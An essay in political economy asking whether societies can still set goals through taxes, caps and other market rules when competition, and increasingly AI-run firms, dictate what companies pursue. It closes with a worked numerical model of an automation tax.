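# Can Societies Still Set Goals Through Market Rules When Competition Dictates What AI-Run Firms Pursue?

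## The argument that goals are set in the rules, not in the firm

In a market economy, managers decide what to make, whom to hire and what to charge. Legislatures, courts and regulators set the rules all managers work under, from property law and liability to taxes and safety standards. Economists and business ethicists have long disagreed about whether a society's goals, such as clean rivers or safe work, belong in managers' decisions or in the rules. The disagreement matters more now that companies are handing decisions to AI systems, because it is easy to imagine human purposes dropping out of economic life as a result. One reply is that people have always put those purposes into the rules rather than into the firm.

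Suppose the owner of a dye works wants to fit a filter so that less waste runs into the river. The filter adds to the cost of every tin, her rivals do without one, and her customers buy whichever tin is cheapest. If she raises her price they go elsewhere, and if she holds it she makes a loss and eventually closes. Her rivals may care about the river as much as she does, but none of them can afford to act alone. On this argument, a cleaner river has to be chosen in the rules that bind every firm in the industry.

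The sociologist Max Weber described her position in 1905. He wrote that capitalism eliminates the manufacturer who keeps working against the norms of the market as surely as it puts the worker who cannot adapt to them out on the street. The German business ethicist Karl Homann opens *Wettbewerb und Moral* (1990) ("Competition and Morality") with that passage, and his answer to it is close to the argument examined here. His answer rests on one idea about how competition works and another about the difference between rules and moves.

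### Selection by profit

The American economist Armen Alchian described a mechanism behind Weber's remark in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Critics had pointed out that managers cannot maximise profit because they do not know the future. Alchian agreed, since every action has a range of possible results and nobody can tell in advance which action will earn the most. But he thought this mattered less than it seemed, because firms that take in more than they spend stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended.

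In Alchian's illustration, thousands of drivers leave Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long the only cars still moving are on that road. An observer who knew where the stations were could have predicted this without knowing anything about the drivers. If the stations were moved to another road, the traffic would move too, although no driver had changed course. Alchian made the same point about wages. Even if every businessman truthfully says that he did not adjust his workforce when wages rose, firms that happened to use less labour for each machine now have lower costs than the rest. More of them survive, so the average firm in the industry ends up using less labour.

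Alchian claimed only that a firm must do better than its actual competitors, so an inefficient firm can survive if its competitors are even less efficient. According to Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Stephen Enke went further in 1951, arguing that where firms compete actively, only those that take the most profitable course, or come very close to it, survive in the long run. In practice, many firms survive without finding that course, and Blume and Easley describe models in which inefficient firms even drive out efficient ones. Enke's version is still worth assuming for the sake of argument because it leaves the dye maker the least discretion, and a case for human choice that succeeds under that assumption does not depend on managers' goodwill.

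### Rules and moves

In *Constitutional Political Economy* (2008), the economist James Buchanan distinguished constitutional economics from ordinary economics, which studies the choices people make within constraints set from outside. Constitutional economics studies the constraints themselves, including how different rules work and how people come to adopt them. Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan summed up their view in *The Reason of Rules* (1985): "Good games depend on good rules more than they depend on good players" (quoted in Cafe Hayek, *Quotation of the Day*, 2014). For example, a football league that wants more attacking play can award three points for a win instead of two, rather than appeal to the coaches.

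Milton Friedman drew the same line for business. In *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits* (1970), he argued that a company should make as much money as it can while staying within "the rules of the game". Much of the essay concerns who has the right to set public goals. Friedman wrote that an executive who cuts pollution further than the law or the company's interest requires is spending other people's money and in effect levying a tax that no voter approved. He thought society should settle such goals through a political process. He also made a practical point that applies to the dye maker: shareholders can dismiss the scrupulous executive, and customers and employees can leave for a less scrupulous firm.

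The rules Friedman had in mind, though, were limited to open competition without deception or fraud. He accepted a larger role for politics only where he thought it unavoidable. Anyone who wants a society to set its goals through market rules needs a more ambitious account of what rules are for.

### Homann's order ethics

Homann's order ethics (*Ordnungsethik*) holds that morality in a market economy belongs in the framework rules, which bind every competitor alike. He included the constitution, statutes, property rights, liability and taxation among these rules. Within them, he argued, firms should compete as hard as they can, without weighing the morality of each transaction.

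Homann held that competition deserves moral support because it is efficient, and efficiency widens everyone's chances of living as they choose. But competition also lowers standards. Homann took the term *Grenzmoral*, "marginal morality", from the economist Goetz Briefs to describe how a firm that saves money by lowering its standards can force the others to follow. Standards usually fall to the legal minimum, and they fall below it where cheats run little risk of being caught or punished. Appeals to conscience do not stop this. Some writers of the time hoped that large companies with comfortable profits would set an example, but Homann objected that morality would then survive only where competition was weak.

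Homann concluded that people have to act where they are not competing. He used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. All the dye makers may prefer a river with filters to one without them, but each would most like to be the only firm without a filter. Left to themselves they will pollute, and only a collective decision backed by penalties gets them out of the dilemma. Homann was aware of an oddity in this arrangement. Firms have to act together on the rules to escape the dilemma over pollution, while the law deliberately keeps them in a dilemma over prices by having a cartel office stop them from acting together.

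This argument does not excuse firms from all responsibility. Homann imagined a company bidding to build a plant in Brazil, where rival bidders would leave out the pollution controls. He did not think anyone could ask the company to include them and lose the contract, but one could ask it to press the government to require them of every bidder, even as it bid without them. He also granted that he was reasoning from an ideal case. In practice, rules have gaps, often because technology has changed faster than the law, and penalties are sometimes too weak. Individuals then have to act on their conscience, as far as a firm can afford it, until the rules are improved.

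The ordoliberals, a school of German economists whose yearbook Homann quoted, had held similar views. According to Wörsdörfer's *Individual versus Regulatory Ethics*, they wanted a state that sets the market's rules but doesn't otherwise intervene, and that is strong enough to resist special interests. Two of them, Walter Eucken and Wilhelm Röpke, also held that good rules are not enough unless people have some ethics of their own. The argument fails without something like these two conditions, a strong state and individual ethics, so both come up again below.

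### The five premises

A society sets goals for its firms through law, regulation, taxation and market design (the deliberate creation of a market's rules, as with tradable permits or auctions). Together, these can be called the collective channel. The argument that this channel is enough, whatever competition does inside the firm, has five premises.

1. **Selection premise.** Competition removes firms that do not do what is most profitable under the rules in force.
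2. **Goal premise.** Choosing rules can amount to choosing ends, and not only limits.
3. **Leverage premise.** Changing the rules changes what is most profitable, and so changes what surviving firms do.
4. **Independence premise.** Those who choose the rules can choose against the firms' wishes, and competition does not force their choice.
5. **Compliance premise.** Firms do what the rules require, or governments can make them.

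*Conclusion.* A society can still set its goals through the collective channel, even when competition dictates what every firm pursues.

The quickest way to see what each premise contributes is to take it away and look at the dye industry again.

Without the selection premise, the owner can fit her filter and stay in business, which removes the reason for looking to the rules. The rules also become less dependable. A tax on waste changes what firms do because a firm that ignores the tax loses money and eventually closes. If firms could ignore costs and survive, some would pay the tax and keep polluting. The same pressure that takes the choice away from the owner lets the legislature influence firms, so the argument needs Weber's picture even if it seems bleak.

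If instead the goal premise is false, rules resemble a highway code, which keeps drivers from hitting each other but does not affect where they go. Friedrich Hayek thought good rules were mostly of this kind. Under such rules, a legislature could forbid certain ways of making dye, but it could not make a clean river one of the industry's goals, and society's ends would be whatever trading produced.

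The leverage premise fails when a rule states a goal without changing which conduct is most profitable. In Alchian's analogy, the legislature has announced a new road without moving the petrol stations. If the fine for dumping waste is smaller than the saving from having no filter, dumping is still the cheapest way to make dye, and competition still removes the firms that don't dump.

People can set goals through rules only if those who make the rules have some choice themselves. A government that isn't independent of the firms it regulates can face the same problem as the dye maker. Her government would like to require filters, but it depends on taxes from the dye works, or the dye makers have said they will move to a neighbouring country that is ready to welcome them. The minister, like the owner, then has a preference about the river but cannot afford to act on it.

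Compliance breaks down in the way Briefs described. When inspections are rare, a factory that installs the required filter pays for it while its rival does not, and the honest firm closes first. Competition then cuts compliance like any other cost. This is the one point where the first premise works against the rest of the argument, because the harder firms compete, the more they lose by obeying a rule that their rivals evade.

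Some of the five claims are more open to doubt than others. Alchian gave good reasons for something close to the first, and the third is ordinary economics if the penalty is large enough. Whether the claims about independence and compliance are true depends on the particular governments and firms, and can vary by country and decade.

### When AI systems run the firm

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, whoever owns it. If the dye works became one, selection would continue as before on Alchian's account, because his argument doesn't depend on what managers think. His example of the cars leaving Chicago would work equally well if the cars had no drivers. The owner may also have had little say in the change. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to firms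 that hand control to faster systems. If they are right, the selection premise explains both how firms become AI-run and what they do afterwards.

Aligning the AI system, in the sense of making it do what the people it acts for want, does not help much. The owner can tell an aligned system to fit the filter, and it will, but the works will then close for the same reason it would have closed under a human manager.

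Replacing human staff with AI does change how well rules work. In a human firm, a foreman may refuse to tip waste into the river at night, or a manager may never notice that it would be cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems may follow existing incentives more effectively, including where those incentives are already bad for people. A badly drafted rule would then do more damage. They also list minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax as burdens on human labour with few equivalents for AI. Many present rules work through a firm's staff in this way, and a minimum wage does little to constrain a dye works with hardly any employees. Homann had already counted new technology among the usual sources of gaps in the rules in 1990, when his example was genetic engineering. The gaps that AI creates are a reason to write new rules, but they don't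 yet give us reason to think that people cannot write them.

Kulveit and colleagues offer such a reason in their thesis of gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, shop and protest, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human work. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reason to educate people, bargain with them and stop short of the worst abuses. If AI systems take over the work, that reason weakens, much as it does in states that live on oil revenue. This can happen without any AI system plotting it. Each firm and government finds AI more useful than people, and those that hold back from using it lose to those that do not. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that a sound state would rescue an economy that was ceasing to serve people, because trouble in one can spread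 to the other. In the end, they argue, people could lose all ability to direct resources or influence outcomes.

The thesis assumes the selection premise and barely challenges the goal and leverage premises. A tax on waste should work at least as well on an AI-run dye works as on a human-run one, and perhaps faster. The thesis most threatens the independence premise, because a government that gets its revenue from AI-run firms and needs little from its citizens has less reason to oppose the firms on the citizens' behalf. It also threatens the compliance premise somewhat. Inspectors, police officers and judges are currently people who can question an order or investigate odd accounts, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that AI labour will be too fast and complex for people to oversee closely.

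A defender of the five premises can reply that a government with less reason to act may still be able to. Ministers who no longer need anyone's labour may still need votes, and the independence premise requires only that they can choose against the firms. The strength of this reply depends on how much elections have influenced governments on their own. Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence on human labour may have mattered more than voting, but they concede that its importance is hard to judge because nobody has ever seen it absent. Every government that has forced an unwelcome rule on an industry also needed its people to work, so past successes cannot show that votes alone would have been enough.

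## When a rule sets a goal and when it only sets a limit

According to the goal premise, some rules set goals for firms, while others only set limits, as a highway code does. A rule's wording doesn't always show which kind it is. Here, a rule sets a goal if its makers chose it to bring about a result and would revise it if the result did not come. It sets only a limit if they would keep it whatever the result. For example, a legislature sets a limit when it forbids dye makers to dump waste on a neighbour's land simply because the land is his. It would be setting a goal if it banned a chemical to bring fish back to the river and was prepared to ban a second one if the fish stayed away.

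### What each instrument decides

Governments have six main instruments for steering firms. The simplest is a prohibition, which rules out one practice and leaves the rest open. When the European Union banned leaded petrol from 2000, refiners still decided how to raise their fuel's octane and what to charge.

With a tax or subsidy, the legislature decides how much an activity should cost or earn, and firms and their customers decide how much of it to do. Ireland put a 15-cent charge on plastic bags in 2002, but shops could still give them to anyone willing to pay. A tax on automation would work the same way.

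A quantity cap fixes the total instead. European fisheries ministers agree each year on a limit, in tonnes, for North Sea cod, and crews decide how to catch the fish. One way to share out the total is to create a property right that firms can trade. In 1986, New Zealand gave fishing companies quotas they could sell, so the government set the total catch and the market determined which boats landed it. Tradable pollution permits work the same way. Hsu's *Prices versus quantities* points out that they have much in common with pollution taxes, because both put a price on each unit of emissions and let emitters decide how much to cut, so most of the cuts happen where they are cheapest.

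A government can also act as a customer. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. They set the price and what the vaccine had to do, and left drug companies to decide whether and how to make it.

Public ownership leaves a firm the least say over its goal, because the state can write the goal into the company's purpose. Sweden's state-owned alcohol retailer, Systembolaget, exists to limit the harm from drinking, and its managers don't try to maximize sales. They can run it this way because the law gives the company a monopoly. A state-owned dye works in an open market would face the same choice as the private owner with her filter, unless taxpayers covered its losses. So public ownership frees a firm from selection by profit only where the state also protects it from competition.

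### Hayek's objection

Hayek, in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, argued that a market has no goals of its own and that lawmakers should not try to give it any. He called the order that arises from trading a "catallaxy", to distinguish it from an economy in the strict sense, such as a household or a firm, where somebody ranks the ends and allocates the means. Two people can trade without agreeing on what the goods are for, or even knowing each other's purposes. They need only rules about who owns what and how ownership changes hands. Hayek thought this was how large societies had learned to live in peace, and that the wish for common goals was an instinct left over from life in small groups. He believed policy should aim only at an abstract order that improves the prospects of any member of society picked at random.

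Hayek (1968) had already sorted rules along these lines in *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought*. He used the Greek word *nomos* for a rule that applies to everyone alike in an unknown number of future cases, regardless of its effects in any one of them. He used *thesis* for a rule that applies only to particular people or serves the ends of rulers. Property and contract law is *nomos*, while a limit on waste chosen to bring back the fish looks more like *thesis*.

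Hayek therefore accepted that legislatures can write goals into rules, and complained that they did it all the time. He feared that enough such rules would turn the market into an organisation, where people carry out tasks for an authority that knows far less than they collectively do.

One of Hayek's arguments does limit the goals a society can set through market rules. He held that no rules of conduct can produce a chosen distribution of benefits among particular people, because every producer would have to know how well off everyone affected by his work already was. A legislature can use general rules to halve the waste in a river, but it cannot use them to ensure that the dye industry's customers, workers and neighbours each get the share the legislature thinks they deserve. To change who has what, it has to tax some people and pay others. Hayek accepted one such payment, a guaranteed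 minimum income provided outside the market.

For goals such as a clean river, though, a rule can combine much of the generality Hayek valued with an end that people have chosen. Suppose the legislature caps the industry's waste at 1,000 tonnes a year. Nobody could derive that figure from property or contract law, so somebody had to choose it, perhaps because the fish survive 1,000 tonnes and die at 2,000. Yet the cap can bind all dye makers alike without assigning any firm a task, and each firm can still use what it knows about its own vats.

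Hayek left some room for this. In the 1968 essay he wrote that a spontaneous order may rest partly on rules that someone has imposed. Barry (1982) asks whether the general rules Hayek relied on arise by themselves or need deliberate design. Econlib's *F.A. Hayek* notes that law made through court decisions can develop badly, for instance by favouring a ruling elite, and that deliberate legislation may then be the only practical remedy. Hayek could answer that such legislation restores fair general rules and doesn't aim at a particular quantity of any good. But legislators who correct the law because they dislike where it has led are judging it partly by its results.

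A tax rate also reflects a chosen goal, though less obviously. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that a decision does to others, so setting the rate requires both facts about the damage and a decision about how much that damage, such as the death of fish, matters. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, observed that such taxes had rarely proved feasible. In their alternative, the government chooses the goal directly by deciding how much pollution is acceptable, then sets the tax to reach that level.

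### Does a society have one ranking of goals?

Hayek's claim that a free society has no agreed ranking of ends has a counterpart in mathematics. Suppose three equal groups of voters in the dye makers' town have to choose its top priority. The first group ranks a clean river first, then jobs, then cheap dye. The second ranks jobs first, then cheap dye, then the river. The third ranks cheap dye first, then the river, then jobs. Two of the three groups prefer the river to jobs, two prefer jobs to cheap dye, and two prefer cheap dye to the river, so the majority's preferences form a circle.

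The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. No method can turn every set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for society while meeting three conditions: it places one option above another whenever everybody does, its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and no single person's ranking always prevails.

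The result casts doubt on talk of "what society wants". If the town council first holds a vote between the river and jobs, and then one between the winner and cheap dye, cheap dye wins. If it starts with cheap dye and the river, and then holds a vote between the winner and jobs, jobs win. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome, even though everyone votes honestly.

Such circles cannot arise if the options lie along a line, as the possible sizes of a cap do, and each voter has a favourite size and likes the others less the further they are from it. Then the favourite of the voter in the middle beats every alternative. Arrow did not show that circles are common, or that a town with one in its preferences has no goals. The goal premise requires less than Arrow's conditions do, only that people can choose an end by a procedure they accept, even if another fair procedure would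 have led them to a different one.

Arrow's conditions also leave out how strongly one person feels compared with another. In *Problems of planning economic policy*, an essay first published in 1959, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen (1998) called the inability to make that comparison the basic imperfection in the design of economic policy. His example was spending on education that raises the pay of unskilled workers at the expense of other groups. Unless someone can weigh the gain against the loss, no one can tell whether welfare has gone up. Tinbergen added that in practice governments settle such questions one way or another.

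### As many instruments as targets

Economists usually take policy as given and predict the results. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, Tinbergen (1952) instead took the desired results as given and solved for the policies. Each target adds an equation and each policy instrument adds an unknown, so a government generally needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets.

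Take an invented dye industry that releases 100 tonnes of waste a day and employs 5,000 people. The legislature wants 60 tonnes and 6,000 jobs. Each pound on the waste tax removes 4 tonnes and costs 100 jobs. Each pound of wage subsidy creates 300 jobs but adds 2 tonnes, because the industry makes more dye. With a tax of *t* pounds and a subsidy of *s* pounds:

waste = 100 − 4*t* + 2*s*

jobs = 5,000 − 100*t* + 300*s*

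A tax of £10 on its own brings waste down to 60 tonnes, but employment falls to 4,000. The legislature can reach both targets by setting the tax at £14 and the subsidy at £8. The tax has to be higher than £10 because the subsidy brings back some of the waste.

The two instruments must also work differently. Suppose the legislature replaced the subsidy with a licence fee, and each pound of the fee removed 8 tonnes and eliminated 200 jobs. Two pounds of tax would do the same, so the legislature would in effect have only one instrument and would still miss its jobs target.

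Real governments have more targets. In the 1959 essay, Tinbergen mentioned five: full employment, balanced foreign payments, stable prices, an unchanged distribution of income and a fixed share of national income for investment. Meeting them all takes at least five instruments. He also described the Dutch Central Planning Bureau's yearly forecast, which estimated the effects of various changes in taxes, wages or rents. Readers could use it to work out which combination of changes would bring the country closer to what they wanted.

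The counting rule matters when competition leaves firms with profit as their only aim. A tax on waste gives them a reason to keep the river clean. If the legislature also wants them to employ people, it needs another rule, since the tax gives them no reason to hire and may give them a reason not to.

### Fixing the price or fixing the amount

The legislature in the example knew exactly how firms would respond. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the American economist Martin Weitzman asked what a regulator should do when it doesn't. A regulator with full knowledge can get the same result from a tax or a cap. Firms should clean up until the last tonne of pollution removed costs as much as its removal is worth, and the regulator can either require that amount or set the tax that leads firms to choose it. If the regulator misjudges the cost, a tax leads firms to clean up more or less than the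 regulator planned, while a cap leads them to clean up the planned amount but spend more or less than expected.

Weitzman imagined a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Too few would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless, so a government does better to order the number it needs than to offer a price for each flight and let airlines respond. This holds even if some airlines could have flown more cheaply than others. A river can present the same problem if a little more pollution would make it unfit for swimming.

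He put the comparison into a formula:

Δ ≈ σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Here Δ is the expected advantage of fixing the price over fixing the amount, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of cleaning one more tonne. C″ is the rate at which that cost rises with each further tonne. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of another tonne changes, and it is negative because each further tonne is worth less than the one before. Fixing the price is therefore better if the cost of another tonne rises faster than its benefit falls, and fixing the amount is better if the benefit falls faster.

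Suppose the regulator's estimate is £10 too high or too low, so that σ² is 100, and the cost of each further tonne rises by £1. Under a tax, firms will then clean 10 tonnes more or fewer than planned. If the benefit of each further tonne falls by only 20 pence, this error does little harm, and the tax is better than the cap by £40 on average. If the benefit falls by £3 a tonne, as it might near the point where swimming becomes unsafe, the cap is better by £100 on average.

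The case for a price is stronger when many firms have costs that vary independently, because a single price leads firms that can cut pollution cheaply to cut more. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that when several jurisdictions pollute one another, each should still compare the slopes of its own benefits and costs, as long as their uncertainties are independent. For greenhouse gases, Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, calculated that a price would bring several times the expected net benefit of a fixed quantity, although letting firms save permits for later years can reverse the ranking.

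Practical matters can outweigh the formula. Weitzman noted that the pollution seeping into the ground from an open-pit mine is hard to measure, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. He also warned that if an executive agency sets prices while the legislature sets quantities, the agency can react faster but may give in more easily to special interests.

Weitzman compared taxes and caps to see which works better, but his comparison also shows that they set different goals. A society that caps waste decides how clean the river will be and accepts whatever that costs. With a tax, it decides how much avoiding each tonne of waste is worth and accepts the level of pollution that results.

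### What people can direct by buying things

People also direct production as consumers. If they stop buying red dye, firms stop making it, without any need for legislation. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, the computer scientist David McAllester (2026) considers an economy that people steer only through their purchases. Machines do all the production and management, and the aim is to maximise what people consume, with each good weighted by its market price. He treats purchases as a kind of vote on what to make, and regards an economy that responds to them as aligned with human values.

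McAllester's main result comes from the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich. Some goods, such as engines, never reach consumers directly and so have no consumer price. A production plan is optimal, in the sense that no small change would improve it, exactly when someone can assign those goods "shadow prices" at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. A central planner and many profit-seeking AI firms could therefore arrive at the same plan. In this model, AI-run firms can serve human purposes while pursuing only profit.

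However, these purposes belong to people with money. Suppose a hundred people spend £1,000 a day between them. One owns the AI-run firms and spends £901, while the other ninety-nine spend £1 each. The owner receives about nine-tenths of the value of all consumption, and by McAllester's measure the economy may be working perfectly. He acknowledges that the rich have more "voting power" and suggests that purchases would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, but he sets questions of fairness aside. His model also leaves out where consumers' money comes from, which matters a great deal in an economy where nobody earns a wage. People who have lost their income can vote for a basic income, if their votes still count, but they can't bring one about through their purchases.

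Hayek granted that the strength of demand depends on how the market distributes incomes, so judging the market by how well it meets demand would be circular. He concluded that nobody should judge the market against a common scale of ends. One could equally conclude that people need some say over the distribution of income before their purchases can count for much. They get that say mainly through rules on property, tax and benefits.

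Even people with plenty of money cannot buy everything they want. The waste in the river is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the one who decides. A shopper who would pay for a clean river has little reason to buy the more expensive tin, because her one tin makes no visible difference. Purchases can also be a poor guide to what people care about. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that records of people's choices mix values with addiction, social pressure and passing fads, so a company may mistake compulsive scrolling for a desire to scroll.

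Still, consumers can express millions of detailed preferences every day, while voters choose every few years among a handful of parties with long manifestos. No legislature could decide how much red dye to make as well as buyers do. But only rules can set a goal for the river, and they also determine how much each buyer can spend.

### Would anything change if people wanted something else?

A legislature can pass rules with clear goals that hardly anyone outside it shares. To tell whether people set society's goals, we can ask whether the rules would change if people wanted something different, and whether outcomes would then change too. A government may ignore voters, or it may pass the clean-water law they asked for and the river may stay as dirty as before.

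A country might hold free elections for forty years and keep the same tax on waste throughout. We can't infer much from the constant tax alone. Perhaps most people have always been content with it, and any government that tried to change it would have lost office. In that case the country passes the test, because the tax would have changed if opinion had. But perhaps no party proposes an increase because every party privately believes it would drive the dye makers away. The elections would be just as free, but the tax would stay the same whatever people wanted.

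To tell these cases apart, an observer needs to look at times when public opinion changed. If polls swung towards a cleaner river after the fish died, but the tax stayed the same under the next three governments, that is evidence that the tax doesn't follow what people want. Polls can also miss goals that people may never have thought of because no party has offered them. Edelman and colleagues give the example of schooling. When politics centres on test scores, voters and parents argue about how to raise them, and hardly anyone gets to say that they would rather have creative or well-rounded citizens. Even a tax that does respond to opinion may come too late to help the fish if it rises ten years after people asked for it.

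The clearest evidence would come from an election fought over the tax. If a party wins on a promise to double it, does so, and the waste falls, then the country can still set goals through market rules. If the party drops the promise after meeting the dye makers, the country can't, even though the election was free.

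## How a tax changes what every competitor does: a worked model

Doubling the tax on waste will clean the river only if it makes it cheaper for firms to pollute less. This is the leverage premise, and it is plausible for pollution because the tax puts a price on something firms used to do for free. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) applies it to a stranger case, in which firms damage their own market. When the firms in its model replace workers with AI, they take wages away from people who buy their products. Every firm foresees this, and all of them would earn more if they all automated less, but none holds back until a tax makes holding back more profitable.

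### Ten firms and the customers they share

The model has N identical firms in one industry. At first, people do all the work. Then AI arrives, and each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate, losing one worker for each task it automates.

A firm saves the difference between the wage and the cost of AI on each task it automates. It also pays an integration cost, which rises as it automates tasks less suited to AI. Workers who lose their jobs recover part of their income through new work or benefits. The industry loses the part of the unrecovered income that they would have spent on its products.

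| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| w | wage per task | £1.00 |
| c | cost of AI per task | £0.30 |
| s = w − c | saving per automated task | £0.70 |
| λ | share of income workers spend in the industry | 0.5 |
| η | share of lost wages that displaced workers get back | 0.30 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | industry sales lost per automated task | £0.35 |
| k | how fast integration costs rise | 1 |

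Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these proportions as an illustration, not as estimates. Suppose ten firms keep producing as much as before. When people spend less, the price falls, and all ten lose the same revenue, whichever firm automated. A firm that automates one more task saves 70p before integration costs and reduces the ten firms' total revenue by 35p. It loses only 3.5p of that itself, and the other nine lose the remaining 31.5p.

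If a firm automates a share α of its tasks and the industry average is ᾱ, its profit per task changes by

*s*α − ℓᾱ − ½*k*α²

The firm's own choice makes up 1/N of the average, so automating slightly more adds *s* − ℓ/N − *k*α to its profit. It keeps going until that reaches zero:

competitive rate = (*s* − ℓ/N)/*k* = 0.70 − 0.035 = 0.665

If the ten firms picked a single rate to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss of sales:

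jointly best rate = (*s* − ℓ)/*k* = 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35

The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/*k*, or 0.315. The firms automate 66.5% of their tasks, though together they would earn the most by automating 35%. A monopolist would choose 35% because it would bear the whole loss. Two firms would choose 52.5%, and as the number of firms grows, the rate approaches 70%, twice the jointly best rate.

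### Why foresight and agreements fail

The formula for a firm's best rate does not include its rivals' choices. The table below uses the same numbers to show why. It gives one firm's change in profit, in pence per task, compared with before AI.

| | Other nine automate 35% | Other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm automates 35%** | +6.1p | −3.8p |
| **Firm automates 66.5%** | +11.1p | +1.2p |

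Each firm earns about 5p more per task by automating 66.5%, whatever the other nine do. So all ten do it, and they end up with 1.2p each instead of the 6.1p they could have had. This is Homann's prisoner's dilemma again. A better forecast would not help, since the firms already know what will happen.

Suppose nine of the ten sign a pact to maximise their joint profit. They would automate 38.5%, while the tenth firm would stay at 66.5% and profit from their restraint. Each of the nine would also gain by quietly breaking the pact. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms cannot easily check how much of a rival's work AI does, and that automation is hard to reverse, so the threat of retaliation does little to deter cheating. Workers cannot fix the problem by bargaining with their own employer either. Severance pay narrows the gap, but the owners of other firms bear most of the lost sales and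 have no part in the negotiation.

### The same firms under a tax

Now the government charges a firm 31.5p for each task it automates, which is the loss that automating the task imposes on the other nine firms. A firm's best rate becomes 0.70 − 0.315 − 0.035 = 0.35.

The owners still want as much profit as possible. Before the tax, a firm earned 5p less per task by stopping at 35% than by going on to 66.5%, but with the tax it earns 5p more by stopping. On Alchian's account, competition used to weed out firms that stopped at 35% and now weeds out firms that go on to 66.5%, whether people or AI run them.

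Owners come out ahead only if they get the revenue back. The tax raises about 11p per task. If the government returns it in equal payments that don't depend on how much each firm automates, every firm keeps the full 6.1p. If the government keeps the money, each firm ends up 4.9p below where it started, which is worse than having no tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer spending the revenue on displaced workers, particularly on retraining, because demand suffers less when workers recover more of their income, and the tax can then fall. That may be the better use of the money, but it gives owners less reason to welcome the tax.

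The 35% target is also based only on profit. The authors calculate what changes if a planner gives some weight to workers' wages. With a fifth of the weight on wages and the rest on profits, the best automation rate in this example drops to 17.5%, which requires a tax of 49p. With a third of the weight on wages, the planner would allow no automation. As with the tax on waste, a legislature that sets the tax rate is also choosing a goal.

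### Rules that leave automation unchanged

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that two popular proposals have no effect on the automation rate. One is a tax on capital income, meaning profits. If the government takes 30% of profits, a firm keeps 70p of every pound it makes at any rate of automation, so the rate that earned most before the tax still earns most after it. The other is a basic income, paid equally to everybody whether or not they have a job. It raises every firm's sales by an amount that doesn't depend on how much that firm automates, so it doesn't change which rate earns most either.

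Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, accepts the paper's core idea but argues that it is wrong about basic income. The paper's claim is fairly narrow. It covers only an unconditional payment out of general revenue, which the paper recommends alongside the automation tax to protect living standards. If a tax on automated tasks paid for the basic income, automation would slow because of the tax, not the payment.

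If wage insurance alone raised the income displaced workers get back from 30% to 65%, the gap would halve, but only because layoffs would do less harm to sales and the jointly best rate would therefore rise to 52.5%. The firms' own rate would rise slightly, to about 68%. Wage insurance would therefore help a government protect incomes, but it would not reduce layoffs.

Even if firms shared all their profits with workers, they would still automate 63.6% of tasks, because workers would spend only half of that money in the industry and most of the benefit would go to rivals. So the leverage premise holds for some rules but fails for others that sound just as relevant. A legislature has to find the rule that changes how much a firm gains from automating one more task.

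### How much depends on the assumptions

The basic model holds wages fixed, although layoffs would normally push them down and make people cheaper to keep. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let wages fall, the gap shrinks but does not close. At a wage of 80p, for example, the saving falls to 50p and the lost sales to 28p, so firms automate 47.2% of tasks when 22% would be jointly best. Falling wages could stop automation altogether only if they came close to the cost of AI, which would leave workers with little to spend anyway.

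Owners in the basic model spend nothing in the industry. If they instead spend half their profits there, the competitive rate drops only to 63.6%, and if they spend nine-tenths, it is still about 52%. With no integration costs, enough spending by owners can make up for all the lost demand, but the authors doubt that real owners spend that much.

The model assumes throughout that all firms are alike. This matters for the tax because a single rate, though simpler, would be wrong for most firms if their market shares differed. A firm with 40% of the market already bears 40% of the loss it causes, so by the model's logic it should pay 21p per task, while a firm with 2% should pay about 34p.

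The paper also models only one industry. It argues that adding others would make the problem worse, since people laid off in one industry buy less from all the rest. That isn't obvious, because money that owners and workers don't spend in this industry may be spent in another, so a loss to these ten firms need not be a loss to the economy.

Calling 35% the best rate has a related problem. The firms' lost sales take the form of lower prices, which benefit people whose income comes from elsewhere. The model's totals include only wages and profits, not this benefit, so 35% is in effect the rate a cartel would choose. The paper also extends the model to AI that produces more per task than a person, and acknowledges that its totals there understate the benefit to consumers. In that extension the gap widens, because each firm also automates to take sales from its rivals, and the tax has to be higher.

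To set the tax, the government needs an estimate of ℓ. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think industry-level figures would be enough, and the tax need not be exact. A tax based on half the true ℓ would still remove three-quarters of the avoidable loss of profit. But a tax more than twice the right size does more harm than none. And if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1, firms would automate too little and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think past layoffs make that unlikely, but even the choice between a tax and a subsidy depends on an estimate, which a government may need AI systems to make.

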